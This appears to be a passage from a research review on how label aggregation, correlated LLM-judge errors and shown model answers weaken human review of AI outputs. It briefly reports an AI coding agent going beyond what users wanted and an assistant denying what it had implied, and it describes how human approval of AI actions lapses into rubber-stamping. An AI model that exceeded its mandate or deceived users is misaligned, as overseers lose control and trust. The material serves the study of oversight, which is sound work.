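The design with two populations requires the share of acceptable replies to differ between the two batches and each rater's error rates to be the same in both. In data pipelines, the same model and reviewer often label replies from both a weak and a strong generator, which would meet the first requirement. It may not meet the second, because the strong generator's mistakes are probably subtler and raters may miss more of them.

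Extra classes widen the gap between the number of unknowns and the number of observed quantities. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, used two language models to sort about 35,000 code comments into six types of task, and combined the labels with Dawid-Skene. Two raters and six classes give 35 observed quantities for 65 unknowns, so the two sets of labels can't determine the models' accuracies by themselves. Any estimate must also depend on something else, such as the algorithm's starting point or the 500 comments that the researchers labelled by hand.

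### How copying breaks the estimates

Three raters give exactly enough information if their errors are independent. The running example shows what happens when they aren't. Its classes are balanced and each rater is equally accurate on both, so the calculation needs no EM algorithm. Let *e* stand for twice a rater's accuracy minus one, and let *c* stand for twice the agreement between two raters minus one. For independent errors,

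*c*₁₂ = *e*₁ × *e*₂

The model's *e* is 0.8 and the blind reviewer's is 0.7. Their product is 0.56, which corresponds to the familiar 78% agreement. With three raters there are three such equations, and solving them gives

*e*₁ = √(*c*₁₂ × *c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃)

This formula estimates a rater's accuracy from agreement alone. The table applies it to four groups of raters, assuming there are enough items that chance variation doesn't matter. As before, the copying reviewers copy a random 90% of the model's labels, and the blind reviewers with overlapping errors catch only half of the model's mistakes.

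| Raters | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model and two blind reviewers | model 90%, reviewers 85% | model 90%, reviewers 85% |
| Model and two copying reviewers | model 99.95%, reviewers 97.8% | model 90%, reviewers 89.5% |
| Model, one copying and one blind reviewer | model 99.2%, copying 98.6%, blind 78.5% | model 90%, copying 89.5%, blind 85% |
| Model and two blind reviewers with overlapping errors | model 97.4%, reviewers 86.9% | model 90%, reviewers 85% |

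With two copying reviewers, the estimates are badly wrong. The method infers a hidden label that would explain why the raters agree. Here their agreement comes mostly from the model's answer, so the method comes close to treating the model's label as the truth. Three copying reviewers would also appear to be 97.8% accurate if the analyst left the model's own labels out of the data, because the reviewers' labels would still contain the model's mistakes.

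The estimated confidence in individual labels is even less accurate. The model and the two copying reviewers give the same verdict on about 95,700 of the 100,000 replies. According to the fitted estimates, fewer than one in a million of these unanimous verdicts should be wrong, but about 8,400 are, or 8.7%. The analyst could not detect the error from the data, because three raters provide seven quantities for seven unknowns and the wrong estimates fit perfectly.

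Adding one honest reviewer doesn't solve the problem. The blind reviewer in the third group is 85% accurate, but their estimated accuracy is 78.5%, the lowest of the three. Walter and Irwig warned that, in medicine, an observer can look less skilful merely because the other observers make the same mistakes as each other. A team that used such estimates to decide which reviewers to keep would dismiss the only one who was judging every item.

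### Tests for shared errors

With a fourth rater, the data provide six more quantities than the model has to estimate, so analysts can at least check whether the assumption of independence fits. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) found that the usual checks work badly. They simulated four medical tests in which only tests 1 and 2 shared errors, and only among people who had the disease. They varied the accuracy of the tests, the prevalence, the sample size and the strength of the dependence across 504 settings, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each. Then they fitted a model that assumed independence and looked for pairs of tests whose agreement the model did not explain.

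Three common diagnostics detected a problem in 65% to 74% of the datasets, but they flagged the pair of tests that shared errors only 10% to 12% of the time. They flagged tests 3 and 4, whose errors were independent, 50% to 65% of the time. The fitted model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the tests that shared errors, by a median of 9 percentage points and by about 40 points in the worst settings.

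The running example suggests why the checks flag the wrong pair. The estimates for the model, one copying reviewer and one blind reviewer imply that a second blind reviewer should agree with the first on 66% of replies, but two blind reviewers actually agree on 74.5%. The estimates account for the agreement between the model and the copying reviewer by rating both as almost perfect, so the unexplained agreement appears between the two blind reviewers, who worked independently. Planted errors, which are items the team slips into the work with a label known to be wrong, give more direct evidence of copying.

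### Which repairs work

Reference labels are the most dependable fix. With them, the analyst can measure how often the model and the reviewer are wrong on the same item instead of assuming that their errors are independent. In the running example, the model would be wrong on about 50 of 500 randomly chosen replies with reference labels. The blind reviewer would catch about 42 of those errors and the copying reviewer about 4, a difference large enough to see even in a sample this small.

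The reference labels have to come from people who haven't seen the model's answers, or they will contain the same mistakes. They also need to be accurate. Walter and Irwig point out that treating a fallible test as perfect leads researchers to overestimate the error rates of the test being compared with it.

Blind raters are the next best option, if there are at least two besides the model. In the running example, the method then recovers the accuracy of all three exactly. But blind raters can still make the same errors as the model, and if they do in the example, the model looks 97.4% accurate. Combining blind raters with a few reference labels therefore works better than using either alone.

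Analysts can also add the dependence to the statistical model. For two raters, the probability that both call a positive item positive becomes

sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + covariance

where the covariance measures how much more often they are right together than independent raters would be. A second covariance does the same for negative items.

Each extra term is another unknown, so this repair requires more data. De Bronsvoort and colleagues added both covariances when they compared two blood tests for Rift Valley fever in 1,473 cattle. They could do so because they divided the cattle into 13 populations, which gave them 39 observed quantities for 19 unknowns. Even then, the plausible range for the sensitivity of one test ran from 66% to 99%. Otero-Abad and colleagues examined 300 foxes with four tests for a tapeworm and began with nine covariances, which gave them 17 unknowns but only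 15 observed quantities. Their Bayesian analysis could still produce estimates, but it had to rely on prior assumptions for the information the data lacked.

Researchers have begun to build similar terms into methods for combining LLM judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) adds a term for each pair of judges and shows that a method assuming independence can choose the wrong label with near-certainty, even when given every judge's correct accuracy. *CARE* (2026) models hidden influences that several judges share, such as the length or style of a response, and reports better combined scores than majority voting or simple averaging.

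These methods work best when the analyst knows where the dependence comes from. In shown-label review, the source is obvious because the reviewer sees the model's label. Simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues show that finding the source from the data alone is much harder.

### Can more LLM judges replace the human?

Dawid-Skene requires enough labels from judges whose mistakes are independent. LLM judges are cheap, so a team short of human raters might add more models to get enough labels, but models that make the same mistakes would not meet the independence requirement.

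Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

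When one model judges another's answers, it marks a wrong answer as right if it shares the mistake. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

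Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as an effective number of independent judges. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

If nine judges' errors are uncorrelated, they count as nine independent judges. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation between judges' errors (φ) was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges cannot raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

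The nine judges came from seven model families. They read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the real panel reached 72%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

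Statistical weighting did little to help. Dawid-Skene scored 70.7% on this test, slightly below a simple majority vote. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, so no weighting of their votes could have produced the right answer on those. Some of these apparent errors reflect real ambiguity, since people disagreed about many of the items. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

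A larger, more recent panel did no better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models from ten providers, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each model labelled 1,000 items in each of three tasks, and each item also had labels from 100 people. Two tasks used sentence pairs like Kohli's, and in the third the models chose which of two explanations better fitted a short story. As a further check, another panel of 32 models judged whether each of 1,000 online comments was toxic.

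Li and colleagues argue that a panel has no single effective size, because the answer depends on what the labels are for. They calculated three:

| Effective size of 32 judges | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Explanations | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes, counting each answer as right or wrong | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Human labels needed to match the panel's estimate of how opinion divides | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
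| Human labels needed to match the variety of the panel's deviations from human opinion | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The top row, which uses Kohli's formula, matters most for a team that wants to catch wrong labels. The thirty-two judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges. The figures for the first task imply an average error correlation of about 0.49, compared with Kohli's 0.39. The newer models' errors may be more correlated because the models are more accurate, as Kim and colleagues' results would suggest, but the larger panel also contained more models from the same companies.

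For tasks that record opinion, the middle row is more relevant. It compares the judges' average verdict with a small random sample of human labels. On toxic comments, 32 judges described the division of opinion about as well as one or two people would. Amin, Tian and colleagues found that a single model prediction was worth three to five human labels, but part of the difference is probably due to what the models were asked. Their model predicted what share of a group would object to a comment, while each of the 32 judges gave a single verdict. A minority view is therefore lost whenever most judges side with the majority.

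The bottom row is higher because judges can differ from people in many ways and still be far from human opinion on average. Variety among judges therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy.

Choosing judges carefully helped more than adding them. If the errors kept the same pattern, doubling the panel to 64 would add at most about 0.12 human labels to the middle row's figures for the three main tasks. Li and colleagues also took small panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members with models that ranked lower individually. In every case they found a swap that raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the panel more varied by removing strong models that largely duplicated each other. They used human labels to score every candidate panel, so a team with no human labels couldn't have found these panels. They also measured the gains on the same items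 they used for the search.

People also make correlated mistakes. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same tasks, roughly twice as many as the nine models. That estimate is probably too high, because Kohli simulated the panels by drawing labels at random from the 100 collected for each item, which removes any habits that particular people share. But Shi and colleagues also found that human and model errors overlap less than the errors of two models do, so a blind human label would probably add more to a panel of 32 LLM judges than another LLM judge would.

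## How does seeing the model's answer change a reviewer's judgement?

Reviewers who see a model's answer before judging tend to move towards it. The earlier calculations assumed a reviewer who copies nine labels in ten, but several experiments have measured how people respond. In some, people who saw the model's answers corrected far fewer of its errors. In one randomised trial, seeing the answers made people faster and more accurate, so the effect depends largely on what the model shows and how easily a person can check it.

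### Labels move towards the suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 online workers made more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Workers marked which of 20 themes each excerpt touched on, such as mistrust of vaccines or a wish to get back to normal. Five workers annotated each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

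A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw the themes that GPT-4 had chosen, presented in different ways:

- a list after the excerpt, headed "Suggested tags:"
- the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI:"
- answers already highlighted in the form.

The table gives the share of GPT-4's themes that the workers also chose.

| Workers who had to agree | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
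|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The highlighted answers raised unanimity the most, from 8% to 38%. Suggestions from a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a weaker effect, with a majority of workers choosing 65% of its themes.

These shifts would change a researcher's conclusions. Workers without suggestions found four excerpts in which someone based their vaccination decision on data, making data the rarest of the personal motives. Workers who saw GPT-4's list found 19, making it tied for second most common.

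Workers took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them. Part of the increase may be because the assisted groups also answered a question about how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted workers reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but their results on simple comprehension checks did not change significantly.

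Schroeder and colleagues then graded the same model labels against each set of human labels. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that the model found. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

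Some of this rise could be legitimate. A worker choosing from 20 themes can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion may bring it to mind. No independent judges decided which set of labels described the excerpts better, so the experiment can't distinguish useful reminders from copying. In either case, 0.79 is not a fair measure of GPT-4's accuracy, because GPT-4's suggestions influenced the labels it was scored against.

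Showing reviewers a different model's suggestions would only partly solve this problem. GPT-4 and Llama scored 0.62 when graded against each other, higher than either scored against the unassisted workers, so reviewers who leaned towards Llama's labels would probably raise GPT-4's score too.

### Fewer corrections where the model is wrong

Reference labels make it possible to tell whether shown answers help or mislead. Shi and colleagues had them for every item in the study of safety-related tasks described earlier, which also tested people who had AI help. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters, some unaided and others with one of two kinds of help:

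- Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short argument. The candidates appeared in random order, and raters did not see how confident the model was in each.
- Gemini divided the question into smaller ones. It filled in answers where it was confident, which raters could edit, and left the others blank.

The table compares the raters' most common answer with each model's separate benchmark answer. The models' own accuracy and the last row follow from other figures in the study.

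| | Sonnet: unaided | Sonnet: candidates shown | Gemini: unaided | Gemini: subtasks shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 65.3% | 65.3% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Human accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Human accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Human accuracy where the model was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because people did better on items the model got right and worse on items it got wrong. A team that measured only overall accuracy would not have noticed that reviewers made over a third fewer useful corrections.

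The two kinds of help had different effects when measured against the break-even rule from earlier. Unaided raters had a ratio of catch rate to false overturn rate of about 1.5, below the 1.9 needed to improve on Sonnet's labels. Seeing Sonnet's candidates lowered it to 1.3, so the help made raters worse at choosing which labels to overturn. For Gemini, the required ratio is 1.7, and the help raised the actual ratio from 1.6 to 2.0, making those raters slightly more accurate than Gemini alone. Copying at random would have left both ratios unchanged, so the raters must have been more selective than that.

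Even the more successful kind of help reduced how much people could add to the model. If the right side were always picked when an unaided rater and the model disagreed, accuracy would be 78.0% for Sonnet, as mentioned earlier, and 76.6% for Gemini. With assisted raters, these ceilings fall to about 72% and 71%. Unaided people's errors overlapped less with a model's than the two models' errors did with each other, and showing people the model's answers reduced that advantage.

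#### Large differences between tasks

Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently, which unaided raters answered poorly. Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy by 6.2 points on Liar's Bench, where raters judge whether an AI assistant has been deceptive, and by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. The drop on factual questions is probably because the model that produced the candidates could not search the web, unlike the benchmarked version of Sonnet, while unaided raters may have looked things up.

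Seeing a model's output also made raters less accurate on some of the items that matter most. In one task, raters decided whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse it. Unaided raters gave the right answer on 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for those who saw Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% for those who saw Gemini's subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose with assistance. If missing an unsafe plan is worse than needlessly refusing a safe one, this is a bad trade even when total accuracy goes up.

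Giving raters a list of candidate answers did little to prevent the problem. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% of the time in a task about which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. They could not see Sonnet's ranking, so they were not simply taking its top answer. The argument for the wrong candidate may have persuaded them, or the items may have misled both people and models.

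For example, in one item from Liar's Bench, an assistant answered a question about the user's "demographic trend" in a way that presumed the user was male, then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive, after 22 to 50 seconds. Sonnet's list included the correct reading, supported by the argument that the earlier answer had implied the user's gender, but it also included the argument that the denial was truthful. Two of the three assisted raters accepted the argument that the denial was truthful.

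Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on a test of cultural knowledge it filled in 96% of the subtasks. In 86.5% of sessions no blanks remained, so the raters were effectively back to reviewing a finished answer.

#### How far the comparison can be trusted

Shi and colleagues call their comparisons of assisted and unaided raters observational. They ran the conditions in separate online studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people judged the robot plans unaided, so a few unusually careful raters could have affected that result. Each kind of help used a different model, so we cannot tell whether the method or the model caused the differences between them.

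The team also found two faults in their data that had skewed the comparison. Some questions had about seven unaided votes instead of three because older judgements were included, which made unaided people look more accurate. On the cultural test, the program that read the answers had discarded 26% of the unaided responses because of their formatting but almost none from the Gemini group, which made the help look better. The published figures correct both faults.

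The main pattern is still fairly convincing because it appeared with two methods and two models. It also fits the shift towards suggested labels that Schroeder and colleagues measured. But the decimals overstate how precisely we know the size of the loss.

### When a shown answer helps

The best evidence for showing the model's answer comes from a study of debt cases in Los Angeles. A court can rule for the plaintiff by default when the defendant does not respond, but staff must first check that the claim meets a list of legal requirements. They spend about four minutes on each case file, which averages 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 court-approved cases and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether.

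The team built an AI assistant that judges each requirement and supports its verdict with quotations from the filings. A reviewer can open the original page with the quoted passage highlighted. To test it, they trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. The reference label for each requirement was the majority verdict of three research assistants.

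Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 6.0%, and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The largest gains came where a reviewer had to find particular facts in a long file. For example, errors fell by 62% in checking what balance was owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. The students' confidence did not rise significantly, unlike that of the workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study.

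When a plaintiff had asked for more money than the original complaint allowed, assisted students rejected the request 94% of the time and unassisted students 61%, so the assistant did not simply encourage students to approve more cases. Each group had only 18 such reviews, which makes the size of this difference uncertain.

For a labelling pipeline, the comparison between the assisted students and the assistant alone also matters. Averaging the published accuracies over the seven requirements gives about 88.4% for unassisted students, 92.7% for the assistant alone and 93.7% for students using it. Copying every recommendation would therefore have produced about four-fifths of the improvement. The assisted students were roughly one point more accurate than the assistant alone, and Worledge and colleagues did not find that difference statistically significant. These results are good for a court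 that wants better decisions, but they are weak evidence that the students were correcting the model.

The study also found some of the over-reliance that Shi and colleagues observed. Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but unassisted students were right somewhat more often on the same requirements. This over-reliance did little damage because the assistant was wrong only about 7% of the time, whereas Sonnet was wrong on more than a third of the items in Shi and colleagues' study.

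The type of task probably mattered too. A person can check a quoted date or balance in seconds but would need much longer to find it in 55 pages. Deciding whether a message is deceptive has no such shortcut, because the reader has to weigh the whole exchange again. Sonnet's arguments gave raters reasons why an answer might be right but no easy way to test it.

It is less clear whether the students benefited from the assistant's verdicts or from its quotations, because no group saw the quotations alone. Shi and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking research in which raters relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its evidence without its verdict. Showing only the evidence might also keep much of the time saving in a court, while letting reviewers reach their own conclusions.

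Worledge and colleagues also acknowledge that the students were new to the work, had more than twice as long per case as court staff, and used the tool in a single session. The study would not have captured habits that develop over weeks of mostly correct recommendations.

### Why reviewers agree with the model

A reviewer might adopt a model's answer for several reasons:

- *Anchoring* is the pull of the first answer a person sees, whatever its source.
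- *Automation bias* means giving an answer more weight than its accuracy justifies because it comes from a machine.
- *Reasonable deference* means accepting an answer because its source is more likely to be right than one's own judgement.

All of these causes produce the same approved label, so the agreement rate can't be used to tell them apart. Even frequent agreement with wrong answers doesn't prove bias, since a reviewer who sensibly defers to a 90% accurate model will also approve the 10% of answers it gets wrong. Experiments can separate the causes by changing the source, the answer or the model's accuracy while keeping everything else fixed.

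#### Changing only the source

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, and told them the grade came from either a colleague or an algorithm. A checklist marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. By that checklist, the fair grade was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, so the proposed grade was always wrong. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

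When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an algorithm. These raw averages differ by about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the algorithm label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. When the proposed grade was too generous, the gap was 1.93 points under the colleague label and 1.81 under the algorithm label, a difference that was not statistically significant.

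The proposed grade and the student's work were identical under both labels, so the result for harsh grades is good evidence that teachers deferred to the machine because it was a machine. The checklist also made the fair grade easy to work out, so teachers had little reason to rely on anyone else's expertise. But general automation bias should also have made them more likely to accept generous grades from an algorithm, and there was no sign of that.

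Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes an algorithm seem competent, which discourages teachers from correcting it. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Teachers rated the grader only after giving their own grade, so the ratings may partly justify decisions they had already made. Teachers also rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that a higher opinion of the algorithm explains most of the effect on harsh grades.

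The label accounts for only part of the remaining error. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade still left nearly half of the three-point mistake uncorrected on average. They may have anchored on the 5, but some may have graded the exercise more strictly than the checklist implied. A group that saw no proposed grade would have shown how much of the error came from the 5.

In a similar comparison, Schroeder and colleagues gave one group a list of suggestions that mentioned AI and another group a list that did not. Agreement with GPT-4 was between 81% and 87% however the suggestions were presented, so mentioning AI made little difference. This fits anchoring better than automation bias, although workers may have guessed that a model had written the unlabelled list. They may also have treated any list supplied by the researchers as good advice.

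#### Checking whether deference was reasonable

The benchmark for reasonable deference is the accuracy a person would have reached by following the model every time. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) applied this benchmark in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants saw a statement and a model's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 90% of the statements rated 90% likely to be true were true.

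If *x* is the model's probability that a statement is true, always following the model gives an accuracy of

max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

On statements the model rates at 90%, a participant who is right less than 90% of the time would therefore do better to follow the model. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants fell significantly short of this benchmark when the model was confident, so they deferred too little. The main cause was overconfidence in their own information rather than too little trust in the model. Participants also made less effort when the model was confident, but this only slightly affected the quality of their own judgement.

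*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure among professional radiologists. Seeing a model's predictions did not improve their performance on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew. This mistake leads people to count the same evidence twice when the model agrees with them, and to become too sure of the shared answer.

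These findings are consistent with the loss of corrections in Shi and colleagues' study, because people can trust a model too little on average and still accept particular mistakes. The raters who saw Sonnet's candidates scored 61.7%, less than the 65.3% they would have scored by always using Sonnet's benchmark answers. They also agreed with more of its errors than unaided raters did. Trusting Sonnet more or less across the board would not have fixed this, because they lacked a way to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

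People can defer to a model reasonably only if they have some idea of how accurate it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested whether people learn this from experience. Participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI adviser that always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants followed the reliable adviser 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time.

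Reviewers may be misled less often than these participants, because the questions were deliberately difficult and a conversation is more persuasive than a bare label. But reviewers usually lack feedback too, because their review is meant to supply the correct answer. If they increasingly agree with the model, it may be because the work feels familiar rather than because the model has proved reliable.

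#### Which data would tell the causes apart

The table lists comparisons that would help to separate the three causes.

| Change in the experiment | If anchoring is at work | If automation bias is at work | If deference is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer is credited to a person instead of an AI model | Agreement stays the same | Agreement falls | Agreement changes only if one source is known to be more accurate |
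| People know that the answer was picked at random | They still move towards it | They mostly ignore it | They ignore it |
| A less accurate model supplies the answers, and people know its accuracy | Agreement changes little | Agreement stays higher than the accuracy justifies | Agreement falls in line with the accuracy |

Each comparison also needs a group that judges without seeing the model's answer, to show how often people would have chosen the same answer anyway. It needs reference labels to show whether the changes were improvements. Asking the same person for a judgement before and after they see the model's answer gives the most detail, because it shows which judgements changed. None of the experiments described here includes all of these comparisons. Together they suggest that all three causes are real, but they don't show how much of the agreement in an ordinary labelling project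 comes from each.

Hiding the model's label until the reviewer has answered prevents anchoring, automation bias and deference from affecting that first answer. If the label has to be visible, the best response depends on the cause. Leaving out the label's source might reduce automation bias but would not reduce anchoring. Feedback on the model's accuracy would help reviewers defer more sensibly.

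Sensible deference can still defeat the purpose of a review. In the running example, the model is right on 90% of replies and the reviewer on 85%, with independent errors. Suppose the reviewer is 85% sure that a reply is unacceptable, and then sees that the model has labelled it acceptable. The odds that the reviewer is right are now

(0.85 / 0.15) × (0.10 / 0.90) = 0.63

After the reviewer sees the model's conflicting label, their own judgement has a 39% probability of being right, so they should accept the model's label. Only someone who was more than 90% sure beforehand should overrule it. A reviewer who is about 85% sure of every judgement and wants to give the most accurate answer would approve all 100,000 labels, and the review would add no information. That reviewer would have correctly followed an instruction to "give the correct label". To learn what the reviewer thought of the reply,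 the team has to ask for that judgement separately, before showing the model's label.

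## When does review turn into routine approval?

A reviewer who approves almost every label may have stopped judging, or almost every label may be right. The approval rate alone can't separate these cases. In terms of the model's accuracy *a*, the catch rate *c* and the false overturn rate *f*,

approval rate = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

Suppose 99.9% of labels are correct and a reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of the correct ones. The reviewer would approve 97.0% of all labels if they caught none of the errors and 96.9% if they caught every one.

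If a reviewer approves a larger share of items than the model got right, the reviewer must have missed some errors. But a team can make this comparison only if it already knows the model's accuracy, which is often what the review was meant to measure. The best evidence on when review lapses therefore comes from studies in which the researchers knew which items were wrong.

### Many approvals in a row

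One large test of this kind involved commands rather than labels. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click reflexively. The figure alone doesn't show that, since most of the commands are probably harmless, but Anthropic also ran an experiment.

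In one study, 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command that would not have run even if approved. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier that Anthropic offers as a replacement for user approval blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

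People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Habit or fatigue could explain the drop. So could differences between testers, if hasty ones got through more requests and so made up more of the later group. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. Even early in a session, people failed to block about five in six dangerous commands, so the check was already weak before requests piled up.

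The testers also added very little to the classifier. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands it missed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it published the experiment to justify making the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command than ordinary users do. The published comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier each blocked, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports tests in which the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user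 wanted. Anthropic wrote that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The 13.6% figure is better evidence about people clicking through requests than about what careful reviewers can do.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the intended work before it starts, and users can compare it with what they wanted. They may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the 39% is not the share of faulty plans they catch. But it does suggest that people who approve nearly every command are still willing to reject other requests.

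### Errors that rarely appear

Each tester in Anthropic's experiment saw only one planted command, so rarity may also have contributed to the low catch rate. Psychologists have found that people searching for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image, miss it more often when it appears less often, which is called the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that real targets appear in well under 1% of cases in both fields.

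Part of the effect comes from a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which rare targets made people report fewer real targets and raise fewer false alarms.

A simplified example shows how large this change can be. Suppose a reviewer has a level of suspicion about each label, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 for right labels and 2 for wrong ones. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. On a two-class task, the reviewer gets the most labels right by rejecting those with a suspicion above

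1 + ½ ln(*a* / (1 − *a*))

| Model's accuracy | Catch rate | False overturn rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 90% | 46% | 1.8% | 94% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.05% | 99.9% |

The reviewer examines every item and is equally perceptive in every row. Their catch rate falls from 84% to 10% because a suspicious-looking label is more likely to be correct when the model is more accurate. Accepting more of these labels is sensible if a missed error does no more harm than a needless correction. If missed errors do more harm, as they would when an unsafe reply is labeled "safe", the reviewer should reject labels on weaker evidence.

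People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. In the eye-movement studies, they looked at fewer objects in each image and decided sooner that no target was present. A reviewer who skims like this has less evidence about each label, and lowering the threshold for rejection won't help them catch errors they never noticed.

People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved the detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports some benefit from larger rewards for rare targets, although prevalence affected performance more than reward did.

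The fourfold increase in misses in image searches may not carry over to checking labels, because a reviewer comparing two replies usually has to weigh their qualities rather than find one hidden object. But if reviewers adjust to the share of errors they encounter, they will catch a smaller proportion of errors as the model improves.

### A model that gets worse unnoticed

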